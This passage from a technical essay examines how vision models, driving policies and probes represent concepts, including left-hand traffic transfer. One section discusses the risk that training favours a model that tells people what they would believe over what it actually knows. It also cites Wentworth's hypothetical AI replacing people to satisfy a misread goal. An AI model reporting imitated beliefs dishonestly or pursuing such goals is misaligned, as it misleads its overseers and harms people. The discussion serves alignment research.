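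| DFN ViT-H-14 | 1.0 billion | 83.4% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE-14+ | 5.0 billion | 82.0% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Each pair is worth 6.7 points in the orientation and colour columns, so small differences there mean little. But none of the ten networks tested scored above 26.7% on orientation. The largest scored 13.3%, the same as the OpenAI network in the table, though it has about 12 times as many parameters. The researchers concluded that larger networks and more data helped with only two kinds of difference, colour and condition.

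Vision-language models tended to fail on the same kinds of difference as CLIP. For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, performance across the nine kinds had a correlation above 0.7 with CLIP's. Adding visual input from DINOv2 helped LLaVA distinguish the images in CLIP-blind pairs. The original LLaVA got 5.5% of the pairs right. Replacing three-quarters of its CLIP input with DINOv2 input raised this to 18.7% but lowered its score for following instructions from 81.8 to 75.8. Supplying both sets of vectors side by side raised accuracy on the pairs to 16.7%, with an instruction-following score of 82.8.

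The benchmark contains only pairs chosen to be hard for CLIP, so it does not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Its scores are for models from late 2023.

### When the language model ignores what the encoder holds

Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 18° apart, so a suitable decoder might be able to distinguish them. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the visual encoder often holds the information but the language model fails to use it.

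In one study, open-source vision-language models answered in words on six visual tasks, such as estimating depth and finding the point in a second image that corresponds to a marked point in the first. Their accuracy was often close to chance, and much lower than that of answers taken directly from their visual encoders.

Fu and colleagues then looked for the source of the problem. Probes recovered the visual information about as accurately from every layer of the full model as from the encoder, so the information was not lost between layers. Learning better prompts helped only a little. When they retrained the encoder, the connecting layer and the language model separately, retraining the language model improved the results most. It also made the answers depend less on the language model's biases, such as favoring certain options in multiple-choice questions.

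*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found the same gap in judgements of how steeply a textured surface slants. Probes on the visual encoder explained over 99% of the variation in slant from its first transformer layer onwards, but the full models failed at the task without extra training. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved the accuracy of several families of models without any training by masking images to highlight the regions that the models' deeper layers had identified as relevant.

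Having a name for something may help the language model use it. Researchers have found that vision-language models match objects across two images much better when the objects have names. A visual difference that no word describes may therefore be present in the encoder's vectors but have little effect on the answer.

Other results complicate this account by showing that the language model does some visual processing of its own. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information useful for separating objects from their background builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), Takishita, Gala and colleagues weakened the visual vectors in three models by limiting how much context the vectors carried, and found that the language model could largely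 make up for the loss.

The CLIP-blind pairs were selected because CLIP represents their images almost identically, while *Hidden in plain sight*, by Fu and colleagues, covers tasks that the encoders can do. One model can have both faults, and they need different repairs. Retraining the language model will not restore a distinction that the encoder has erased, because the error limit for merged inputs still applies. A better encoder may not help if the language model doesn't use the information its current encoder provides.

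The faults are harder to tell apart when a probe fails. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested probes on 14 visual encoders and warns that a score close to that of a probe trained on shuffled answers does not prove that the information is missing. Its probes used the average of an image's patch vectors. Unless a patch's vector also encodes its position, a patch showing a car adds the same amount to that average wherever the car is, so averaging could hide which side of the road the car is on.

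Some basic visual failures persisted in more recent models. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two objects was closer. With a single depth cue, their accuracy reached only 54% for the most useful cues, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the models did significantly better than chance, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5, though both were well behind the newest models when the results appeared.

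### New things that pass as familiar

A classifier can only choose among the classes it was trained on, so engineers often add a rule to detect new kinds of object. The rule treats an object as unknown if its highest class score is below a threshold. According to the familiarity hypothesis, this rule mainly detects the absence of familiar features and seldom responds to the presence of new ones.

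Suppose a classifier's score for "bicycle" gains 3 points for wheels, 2 for handlebars and 2 for a frame, and the threshold is 4.

| What the image shows | Familiar features found | Score | Treated as new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Wheels, handlebars, frame | 7 | No, correctly |
| Unicycle | Wheels | 3 | Yes, correctly |
| Bicycle partly behind a hedge | Wheels | 3 | Yes, wrongly |
| Bicycle beside a hoverboard | Wheels, handlebars, frame | 7 | No, although the hoverboard is new |

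Researchers tested the hypothesis by blurring the main object in photographs to find which features responded to it. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and showed it seven new kinds. In the image it rated most unfamiliar, weaker responses from features that normally support a class accounted for about 83% of the drop in score. Across the 857 images of new objects, these features explained nearly all of the variation in the classifier's unfamiliarity ratings.

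Blurring familiar objects also made them harder to distinguish from new ones, as the hypothesis predicts. The AUC for detecting new objects fell from 0.67 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

In a test with six known classes and four new ones, the highest class score was better at identifying images from new classes (AUC 0.88) than a standard measure of how far an image's vector lies from those of the known classes (AUC 0.60). Training had moved the known classes into separate clusters, while the new images lay mostly in the middle of the space, often with small activations.

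Training on more classes made new objects easier to detect. With ten known and ten new classes, the AUC was 0.76. It rose to 0.89 when the researchers also trained the network on 80 other classes, even though they ignored the scores for those 80 when looking for new objects. The extra classes probably made the features more specific, so new objects activated fewer of them by accident.

Detecting new classes by their missing features works worst when a new class closely resembles a known one. The classifier then confidently gives the new object a familiar label, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the familiarity trap. A British street may be an example for a model trained in France, because it contains cars, lanes, kerbs and signs, and only their arrangement is new. The detector could rate the street as entirely normal.

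### When people leave a concept off the list

A concept bottleneck model is easier to check because it first predicts the value of each concept on a list that people have chosen, and then computes its answer only from those values. For example, it might predict whether a bird has white upper parts and a gull-like shape, and use those predictions to decide whether the bird is a gull or a tern.

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, study a simple version. Let a be the activations that a larger network produces for an input. The model computes

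ĉ = Qa and ŷ = σ(w·ĉ + b),

where ĉ lists the predicted concepts, σ turns the final score into a probability, and training adjusts Q, w and b. The loss is the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

If the list leaves out something the task needs, the model may simply make more mistakes. It may also smuggle the missing information through the listed concepts, which researchers call leakage. Suppose engineers train a model to choose a side of the road but list only two concepts, "wet road" and "dry road". The model could learn to predict these values:

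| Scene | "Wet road" | "Dry road" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road in France | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Dry road in France | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Wet road in Britain | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| Dry road in Britain | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

A final layer that chooses "left" when the sum is above 1.05 is always correct. The concept predictions are also all correct when rounded to 0 or 1, and their squared error per scene is only 0.025 in Britain and 0.020 in France. An engineer who read these predictions would conclude that the car keeps left because of the weather.

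Leakage also makes corrections dangerous. If the engineer changed the values for a wet British road to exactly 1 and 0, the sum would fall to 1.00 and the car would switch to the right-hand side. Rounding the concepts before the final step would stop the leakage, but the model would then have no way to choose the correct side. Some designs openly let extra information bypass the concepts. This restores accuracy, but people can no longer see everything that affects the answer. The alternative is to find the missing concept and add it to the list.

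### Looking for the missing concept

Parisini and colleagues propose a test for whether a list of concepts is incomplete. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and tracks two distances along its surface, one to the North Pole and one to the South Pole. When one distance grows, the other shrinks. But if the traveller goes underground, both shrink, because the sphere at that depth is smaller. The traveller has no concept of depth, so the two known concepts seem to contradict each other. They call this "concept frustration".

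To detect it in a model, they take the directions q₁ and q₂ that represent two listed concepts. They compare these with directions d that a sparse autoencoder has found in the same activations without being told what to look for. Let s be a measure of similarity between −1 and 1. The three directions are frustrated if

s(q₁, q₂) and s(q₁, d) × s(q₂, d) have opposite signs.

Suppose the two listed concepts have a similarity of −0.6. If a direction d has similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 to them, the product is +0.20, which has the opposite sign to −0.6, so the three are frustrated. If another direction has similarities of 0.7 and −0.3, the product is −0.21, which has the same sign as −0.6, so there is no contradiction. The frustration score for a pair of concepts is the size of its largest contradictory product, here 0.20.

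The ordinary angle between directions did not reveal frustration in their tests. They therefore train a separate classifier on the same task, without a concept list, and give more weight to directions that affect its prediction where it is unsure. The similarity is

s(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu × vᵀFv), where F is the average of p(1−p)ggᵀ.

Here p is the classifier's predicted probability and g is the gradient of its score with respect to the activations. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The average covers only inputs near the boundary between the two answers.

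In 50 simulations of the traveller's problem, frustration scores were higher on a round Earth than on a flat one (p = 0.005). Parisini and colleagues also created 600 artificial datasets in which they controlled how the missing concepts related to the listed ones. Concept bottleneck models were less accurate when the missing concepts worked against the relations between the listed ones than when they reinforced them. The accuracy of classifiers without a concept list did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the task itself had not become harder.

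They also derived a formula for the best accuracy possible from the listed concepts. In the simplest case there is one listed and one missing concept, both equally important to the answer. Let ρ be their correlation, and let the part of the answer that the listed concept cannot predict have a variance of 1. If the listed concept also has a variance of 1, the best accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(1 + ρ)/π.

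This gives 81% for ρ = 0.5, 75% for ρ = 0 and 65% for ρ = −0.5. A missing concept therefore does more damage when it is negatively correlated with the listed one, because the listed concept then predicts the answer less well.

A weakness of the frustration score is that the signs can never conflict if g always points the same way, because every similarity is then either 1 or −1. In an ideal classifier for the 600 artificial datasets, g would always point the same way, because both the labels and the activations depend linearly on the concepts. The frustration that Parisini and colleagues measured there must therefore come from differences between the trained classifiers and the ideal one.

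Parisini and colleagues also tried the method on real data. In one test, a model detected sarcasm in news headlines using positive and negative sentiment, and the missing concept was the intensity of the sentiment. In the other, a model told gulls from terns, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tests, adding the missing concept lowered the frustration score of the other two concepts. The evidence is thin, with p = 0.049 in each test from ten overlapping splits of the data. They also chose concepts that they already knew to be frustrating, so the tests did not require the method to find a concept that nobody had thought of.

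### When people and models divide the world differently

People ask questions in human categories, which a model has to translate into its own. Suppose a model tracks the bacteria in everyone's body, while its user knows only that people are sometimes "sick". Answering "Is Alice sick?" requires determining which bacterial states count as sickness. Translating the model's representation back into the user's terms discards most of what it encodes, because the user has no categories for it.

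Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry that training could produce the wrong translation. Suppose a car's camera freezes on an empty road, and the model can tell that the camera has frozen but a person watching the video cannot.

| What is happening | What the video shows | Honest answer to "Is the road clear?" | Answer a person would give from the video |
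|---|---|---|---|
| The road is clear | Empty road | Yes | Yes |
| The camera has frozen and a lorry is ahead | Empty road | No | Yes |

Let ω be the video, s′ a state of the world in the model's terms, and s a state in the person's terms. The honest method forms the model's own beliefs, P′(s′|ω), and translates them into the person's terms with a map c before answering. The imitating method predicts the beliefs the person would form, P(s|ω), and bases its answer on them. The two methods give the same answers whenever the video is reliable. If frozen video also fools the people who label the training data, training will favour the imitating method.

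Training may favour imitation even when every label is correct, if imitation is simpler to learn. The honest method needs the map c, which could be very complicated, and the imitating method needs a model of what people believe. It is unclear which is simpler, because c and the model's own picture of the world already imply much of what people believe.

One possible remedy is to require similar situations to have similar translations. If only half of the camera's picture froze, a person would notice and say that the camera was broken, but if all of it froze, the same person would say that the road was clear. A faithful translation would not change so abruptly between similar situations. However, it is hard to specify which situations count as similar without relying on the faulty translation.

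A mismatch between the model's concepts and people's may matter less than it seems, because events that people cannot understand are dangerous only if they have consequences that people do understand. Someone who knows nothing about bacteria still cares whether a patient recovers. But this helps only if the model's reports of those consequences are honest.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth considers a more extreme case in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, where human concepts have no faithful translation into an advanced AI's terms. Such a system could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words mean. An AI trained to protect humans would protect whatever its nearest category contained, and might replace actual people with something easier to maintain. Attempts to read its internal states would give only rough correlations that fail in new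 situations. Wentworth adds that a translation could exist but be so long that only extremely precise training could instil it.

Wentworth does not expect this outcome. He favours the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a capable AI will be able to represent most human concepts faithfully and fairly briefly. The usual argument for it is that people and machines face the same world, and certain summaries of that world are useful to anything that makes predictions. He puts the probability of the opposing view, which he attributes to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, at about 10–20%.

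Yudkowsky's reply is less absolute than that description. He would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an advanced AI. He expects its concepts to differ more from ours when they are about possible actions, and most when they depend on the thinker's own mind. His example is "easy to understand", a category that a system may lack if it does not experience effort. He puts human values and the willingness to accept correction in this last group.

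Others in the discussion objected that an AI that has to predict human behaviour would need a model of human values, because people's values affect what they do. It would even need to model values that people profess but do not act on, since people use these to describe themselves. This argument best supports the claim that the AI would represent values as facts about people. It does not show that the AI would adopt them as its own goals, and Wentworth doubts that current training methods can reliably give an AI the goals its builders intend.

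Yudkowsky points to the opacity of systems such as GPT-3 and to how differently they and humans came about, while Wentworth's side relies on the efficiency of shared summaries. Neither relies on measurements of actual models. Shani and colleagues' comparison gives each side some support, since language models partly reproduced human groupings of everyday objects but mostly failed to match people's judgments of which members are typical. It did not cover values or concepts such as "easy to understand", where the two sides disagree most. The driving-side convention is closer to electrons, because it is a fact about the world outside the model. On either view, a model that had to predict traffic in both France and Britain could well form a version of the concept that people would recognise.

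## Driving on the other side of the road

Traffic keeps right in American cities and left in Singapore, so moving a trained driving model between them tests what it has learned about the driving-side convention. But the cities also differ in lane width, street layout and traffic, and any of these differences may cause a model to fail. A model may also succeed by following the lanes, without a concept of the convention.

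### From Las Vegas to Singapore

In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) introduced nuPlan, a collection of 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They trained a planner called UrbanDriver on the Las Vegas recordings alone. It receives numbers that describe the map and other road users, not camera images, and learns to output the path the human driver took.

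They then tested the planner in all four cities. The open-loop score measures how close the planned path is to the human driver's. In the closed-loop tests, a simulated car follows the plan, so one mistake can lead to another. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the car.

| City | Traffic keeps | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
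|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Right | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Boston | Right | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pittsburgh | Right | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | Left | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Karnchanachari and colleagues suggest that left-hand traffic explains Singapore's low scores, but they did not test its effect separately. With reactive traffic, the score was 0.39 lower in Singapore than in Las Vegas, but it was also 0.25 lower in Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right. If Singapore were otherwise as unfamiliar as Pittsburgh, the driving side would account for the remaining 0.14, or about a third of the drop. This is only a rough guess, because Singapore may be less familiar than Pittsburgh in other ways too.

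The scores also combine several kinds of mistake. Each closed-loop scenario's score is a weighted average of measures such as progress and comfort, multiplied by four checks, including one for driving in oncoming lanes. If the weighted average is 0.8, a driving-direction check of 0.5 reduces the score to 0.4, and a check of 0 reduces it to 0. But leaving the road also gives a score of 0, so an average score of 0.18 doesn't show how often the planner drove on the wrong side.

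### Keeping left in Boston

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) show individual cars making this mistake. They trained one policy, a network that chooses a car's next movement, to imitate drivers in Boston, and another to imitate drivers in Singapore. Each policy learned from 3,200 nine-second nuPlan scenes. Ten times a second, it receives the car's speed and goal, the states of up to 63 other vehicles, and up to 200 nearby pieces of road.

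The tests used 800 other scenes from each city, and the same policy drove every moving vehicle. A car succeeded if it came within 2 metres of its goal before the nine seconds ran out. In one Boston scene, a car driven by the Singapore policy drifts left into the oncoming lane and hits another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. Three of the four cars collide, two leave the road, and none reaches its goal. The Boston policy makes the opposite mistake in Singapore, where two cars drift right and collide head-on after 3.3 seconds.

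In these scenes the policies behave as if they followed a fixed rule of keeping to one side. Wang and colleagues describe the road input as nearby road edges and lanes, with 13 numbers for each piece. If those numbers include the direction of each lane, the policies had a cue that works in both cities and did not rely on it. Training a network to imitate Boston drivers does little to teach it that cue, because keeping to the right of the road usually predicts the same movements.

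The table shows how all the attempts ended.

| Outcome | Boston policy in Singapore | Singapore policy in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 42.3% | 36.7% |
| Failed after leaving the road | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Failed after a collision | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Failed after both | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Ran out of time without either | 20.5% | 33.3% |

Only 4% of the attempts in Singapore and 11% of those in Boston involved collisions, but these figures may miss some driving on the wrong side. If every car on a Boston road drove on the left, they could all pass each other safely. They might still miss their goals, since 2 metres is less than the width of a typical lane, and the table would count them as running out of time.

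### How much does the driving side matter?

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of driving side by mirroring the map of Singapore so that traffic kept right. If driving side were the main problem, the Boston policy should have done almost as well on the mirrored map as a policy trained in Singapore does on the original.

| Policy | Original map of the other city | Mirrored map | Local policy on the original map |
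|---|---|---|---|
| Boston policy in Singapore | 42.3% | 44.0% | 55.5% |
| Singapore policy in Boston | 36.7% | 38.2% | 55.8% |

In Singapore, mirroring closed only 1.7 points of the 13.2-point gap between the Boston policy and the local one, and in Boston it closed 1.5 points of a 19.1-point gap. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as Singapore's narrower lanes. In one scene, two cars driven by the Boston policy drifted off a narrow road within 2.4 seconds.

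The test probably understates the effect of the driving side. If a car would fail both because it keeps to the wrong side and because the lane is too narrow, fixing only one of these problems won't prevent the failure. The local policies were also weak to begin with, failing in more than 40% of their attempts at home. Even so, the mirrored maps are a reason to doubt that left-hand traffic explains most of UrbanDriver's poor scores in Singapore.

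### A policy that adapts without seeing left-hand traffic

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) report in *TerraZero* that policies trained only on right-hand roads drove well in Singapore. They trained the policies by self-play, in which many copies of a policy drive together in a simulator and learn from rewards and penalties. The policies started with random weights and used no recordings of human driving. Most of their maps show real roads, but five show synthetic towns.

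One policy was trained on nuPlan's American cities and another on all of nuPlan, including Singapore. Wu and colleagues tested both in Singapore for realism, which measures how closely simulated vehicles match the behaviour of recorded ones. The policy trained only on American cities scored 0.747, and the one trained on all of nuPlan scored 0.748. A third policy, trained on Waymo's separate dataset from roads where traffic keeps right, scored 0.753. Differences this small mean little because each score is an average over only about 100 scenarios.

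The realism score is a weak test of which side of the road a car uses. The score combines speeds, accelerations, distances to other vehicles and to the road edge, collisions and departures from the road. On a symmetrical two-way street, a car on the wrong side can be as far from the nearest edge as a car on the correct side. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which used a similar score, the Boston policy scored 0.680 for realism in Singapore and the local policy scored 0.701. The policies' success rates differed by 13 points despite this small gap in realism.

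Wu and colleagues' safety score is better evidence. The policy drove one car among vehicles that replayed their recorded movements, so the other traffic kept left. The score is the lowest of four measures, one of which is for driving in the correct direction. Five policies averaged 0.833 in Singapore. Four had trained only on right-hand maps, including one trained only on the synthetic towns. Even if the fifth scored a perfect 1, the other four averaged at least (5 × 0.833 − 1)/4, or 0.79. They could not have scored that well if they had regularly driven into oncoming traffic.

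### How the map gives the answer

The policy's input includes the direction of every nearby lane, so it doesn't have to infer which side of the road to use. Wu and colleagues describe each piece of road with seven numbers, which cover its position, length, width, type, and direction, given as the cosine and sine of its angle to the car. The direction is (1, 0) for a lane that runs the same way as the car and (−1, 0) for a lane of oncoming traffic.

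| Two-way street | Lane with direction (1, 0) | Lane with direction (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | On the right | On the left |
| Singapore | On the left | On the right |

A policy that drives in the lane marked (1, 0) is correct in both cities. The rule doesn't depend on left or right, so it needs no change when the car moves to Singapore.

The reward also trains the policy to follow this rule. Ten times a second, the simulator subtracts α|θ| from the reward, where θ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the nearest lane, and α is a weight between 0.00025 and 0.025. When a car drives the wrong way down a lane, θ is π. At the highest weight, the car then loses 0.025 × π × 10, or about 0.79 points per second, compared with the 1 point it gets for reaching a goal.

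In the realism test, the car's starting position is another clue to which side to drive on, because each vehicle starts where a recorded vehicle was, which in Singapore is normally on the left. The simulator can also choose goals by following connected lanes forward, so the goal may point the car towards the correct side.

Wu and colleagues call the result emergent left-hand driving. They explain it as the policy learning to follow the local lane layout instead of a fixed direction. That explanation fits the inputs and the reward. They attribute this learning to how they varied the cars' handling and the rewards during training. To test this, engineers would need to train one policy without the variation and another without the lane directions.

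A hand-written planner can do the same thing. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested one that searches the map for a path along lane centrelines and adjusts its speed to the car ahead. Those steps need no rule about left or right. The planner scored 0.76 in their main test with reactive traffic, while UrbanDriver scored 0.67. (The reactive vehicles used a similar rule for their speed, which may have helped the hand-written planner.)

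The Singapore result therefore rules out a fixed habit of keeping right, but it doesn't show whether the policy has a concept of the convention. A network might infer from the lane directions that traffic keeps left and use that elsewhere, but the test doesn't require it to.

### A test that would separate the explanations

The ideal test would show the policy a road sign and later put it on an empty, unmarked lane. Wu and colleagues' policy could not pass, because it is a feed-forward network that receives only the current situation and has no memory of the sign. It could still work out which side to drive on at each moment from the roads around it, so a fair test has to show it the evidence at the moment it makes the decision.

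Engineers could use a map in which the road ahead has edges but no lanes or directions, while the side streets still have both. They would start the car in the middle of the road, remove the other traffic and hide the goal. Hiding the goal would not disrupt the policy's driving, because 30% of the vehicles in its training had hidden goals. The policy would also need some training on roads with missing lanes, so that the missing information was not new to it.

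| What the policy has learned | Side streets show left-hand traffic | Side streets show right-hand traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed habit of keeping right | Moves right | Moves right |
| To follow the lane directions on its own road | No consistent choice | No consistent choice |
| To infer the convention and apply it | Moves left | Moves right |

The road ahead is the same in both columns, so if the car consistently switches sides, the side streets must be the cause. If it does not switch, the policy might still encode the driving-side convention without using it here.

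### Mirrored training images

If the model steers from camera images, engineers can mirror images of right-hand driving to imitate left-hand driving. Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues tested this on Australian highways in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025). They trained two networks, PilotNet and the larger ResNet, to predict a steering angle from each image, using either original or mirrored images from the United States. They then fine-tuned copies of both versions of each network on images from about five hours of Australian driving. The table shows the mean squared error on Australian roads.

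| Training | PilotNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| American images | 343.59 | 359.57 |
| Mirrored American images | 930.03 | 824.27 |
| American images, then Australian images | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| Mirrored American images, then Australian images | 3.51 | 3.88 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the Australian images. Mirroring the American images beforehand lowered the remaining error by 16% for PilotNet and 7% for ResNet. If the errors are in degrees, PilotNet's typical error fell from about 18.5° to 2.0° with fine-tuning alone, and to 1.9° with mirroring as well.

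Mirroring without fine-tuning made the predictions much worse. Mehraban and colleagues blame reversed road signs and other features that look wrong in a mirror. Another possibility is that the steering angles did not match the images. When an image of a left-hand bend is mirrored, the road bends right, so the steering angle has to change sign too. The paper describes mirroring the images but does not mention reversing the angles.

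If the steering angles kept their original sign when the images were mirrored, the network learned to steer left on right-hand bends, and its predictions on real roads would tend to be the opposite of the correct ones. The correlation between predicted and actual steering was negative, at −0.47 for PilotNet and −0.55 for ResNet. Reversed signs alone would be more likely to produce a correlation near zero. Fine-tuning could correct the angles while keeping useful features learned from the mirrored images, which would explain why mirroring helped in the end.

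Mehraban and colleagues also measured how much each part of the image influenced the predictions. In PilotNet, the area to the left of the lane accounted for 25% of the influence after training on American images, 75% after training on mirrored ones, and 53% after mirroring and fine-tuning. The version with the 75% share had by far the largest error, so greater influence from the left side is poor evidence that a network has learned to drive on the left.

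The experiment provides little evidence about choosing a side of the road, because it covered only highways, where the main task is to stay in the lane the car is already in. The American and Australian recordings also differed in more than the driving side, so the large errors before fine-tuning may have other causes. A test on two-way streets and at junctions would be more informative.

### Telling the model where it is

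Engineers can also give the model the car's location as an input, so that it can learn different behaviour for scenes that otherwise look the same. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (2023), which Mehraban and colleagues cite as an example of transfer between places, does this with the car's region.

How well this works in a new country depends on how engineers describe the location to the model. Suppose they take the earlier linear model, in which +1 means the right half of the road and −1 means the left, and add separate inputs for London, Sydney and Tokyo. Training in Paris, London and Sydney sets the default to +1 and the weights for London and Sydney to −2. The weight for Tokyo never changes, so if it started near zero, the car drives on the right in Tokyo, where traffic keeps left.

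A single input that is 1 wherever traffic keeps left would solve this problem, because data from both London and Sydney would train the weight used in Tokyo. Engineers would then supply the convention, and the model would only have to learn how to apply it. The engineers would also have to know in advance that the driving side was the relevant difference between the cities.

Written traffic rules can supply the same information. Wang and colleagues' system, LLaDA, uses a language model to interpret a region's traffic code and correct driving plans that break it. They note that this works for explicit rules, such as which side to drive on, but not for things the code leaves out, such as how to move smoothly through an unusual junction.

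### Practising on a map of the new city

Wang and colleagues' remedy is NOMAD, which trains a policy in a simulation of the new city. It needs a map of the lanes, speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic, but no recordings of local drivers to imitate. For Singapore, a program created 25,600 scenes by placing cars on lanes and giving them goals further along. Copies of the Boston policy then trained by driving together for a billion steps, which took 72 hours of computing time on NVIDIA A100 chips.

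A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. None of these rewards depends on which side of the road the car uses. The convention comes from the map, because each car starts in a lane, faces the way its traffic travels, and has a goal further along the connected lanes. In Singapore those lanes are on the left, so a car that drifts right is likely to meet other cars and miss its goal.

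Rewards this simple could lead to odd driving, so NOMAD also penalises the new policy π for moving away from the Boston policy π₀. The penalty is 0.08 times the average of

D(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(a) ln(π₀(a)/π(a)),

where a runs over the possible actions. Suppose that in some scene the Boston policy keeps right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, and the new policy reverses these numbers. Then D = 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76, and the penalty is about 0.14. This is small compared with 0.75 for a collision, so it is worth changing sides to avoid one. (The comparison is rough, because the training method does not simply add the two together.) Where Boston's habits still work, a change brings the penalty without any benefit.

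The best versions of the adapted policy reached 87–94% success in Singapore, compared with 42% before practice. The share of attempts that failed after a car left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and the share that failed after a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The Singapore policy's overall failure rate in Boston fell from 63.3% to 13.6%. In the Boston scene with the earlier head-on crash, the adapted policy kept all four cars on the right, and they reached their goals.

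Wang and colleagues also compared several alternatives for moving the Boston policy to Singapore:

- Imitating 3,200 recordings from Singapore gave 55.5% success.
- Practising in Boston instead of Singapore helped a little, but success in Singapore levelled off far below NOMAD's.
- Practising in Singapore from scratch, without first imitating anyone, gave about 99% success but less realistic driving.
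- Imitating Singapore drivers and then practising there did only modestly better than NOMAD.

Practising in Boston brought limited benefit, whereas Wu and colleagues succeeded after self-play on American roads. Their training rewarded cars for following the direction of the lane, used a wider range of maps, and varied the cars and traffic much more. Any of these differences could explain why their policy transferred and the other did not.

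Not all of NOMAD's improvement comes from learning which side to drive on. When Wang and colleagues moved a policy from Boston to Pittsburgh, where traffic also keeps right, practice improved it by a similar amount. The policy adapted to left-hand traffic may have only swapped a habit of keeping right for one of keeping left. Testing it in Boston again would help show whether it had learned to follow the lanes instead.

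The simulated task is also easier than real driving. NOMAD and TerraZero both receive exact positions and detailed maps, so their policies do not have to recognise lanes or vehicles in camera images. NOMAD's success rate fell when the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving instead of being controlled by the same policy, but stayed well above its level before practice. All of nuPlan's Singapore scenes come from a single district, and Wang and colleagues tested the policy on streets whose maps it had practised on.

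### Expansion to new countries

According to Wang and colleagues, companies still usually adapt a driving model to a new place by recording local driving and fine-tuning the model on it. They cite an April 2025 Reuters report that Waymo would begin gathering data in Tokyo, with people driving the cars.

The British company Wayve makes a stronger claim about transfer, based on a 2025 tour of 500 cities. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, a large driving model can handle a new city without local data if the city is similar enough to those it trained on, but cities with clearly different traffic patterns still require local recordings. This is Wayve's own account, and it doesn't separate the driving side from other differences between cities. A model trained on both British and American roads has already seen both conventions, so its success in another left-hand country would not test whether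 a model can learn to drive on the left from right-hand traffic alone.

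## Looking for a concept in a model's activations

A driving policy that keeps left in Singapore may only be following the lane directions on its map. To find out whether it also has a concept of left-hand traffic, engineers can look for the concept in its activations. They can train a probe for a concept chosen in advance, or use a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into many directions and search those for the concept. Both methods can miss a concept the model has, and a probe can also seem to find one the model never learned.

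### How to train a linear probe

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the model's activation vector for an input at one layer, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Researchers run the frozen model on labelled inputs, save h for each one, and adjust only w and b until p matches the labels. They then test the probe on inputs that they kept out of training. They usually train a separate probe for every layer, and they should pick the best layer without using the test inputs, because the highest of 30 or 40 test scores is partly luck.

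Most of the work goes into preparing the input texts. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two new texts from each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, a man announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and a woman posts that she needs her followers to see something. A language model then labelled every text again, and they kept only the pairs whose labels differed.

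In Llama-3-8B, the probes for all four concepts scored well above 50% at every layer except the input layer, where the probe received only the last token's vector, before the model had added any context. Accuracy also stayed good when Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the activations until the probe had fewer than 80 parameters, which leaves a probe little room to learn the concept by itself. But the paired texts differ in their wording, and texts about ambition tend to contain words such as "aim". A probe trained on the average of the input word vectors is a useful comparison because it shows how well vocabulary alone predicts the concept.

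### Controls for memorising

An activation vector in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers. A linear classifier with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of up to about 4,000 examples, so its accuracy on the training inputs is very weak evidence that the model has the concept. Testing helps only if the test inputs are new. If "Kenya" appears in both the training and the test sentences, the classifier can memorise the label "left" for Kenya's vector.

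Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They compared how well probes identified a word's part of speech with how well they predicted a random label, which each word in the vocabulary kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn the random labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe and a larger probe with a hidden layer both identified about 97% of the parts of speech. The linear probe had a selectivity of 26 points and the larger probe less than 5, so the larger probe had learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones.

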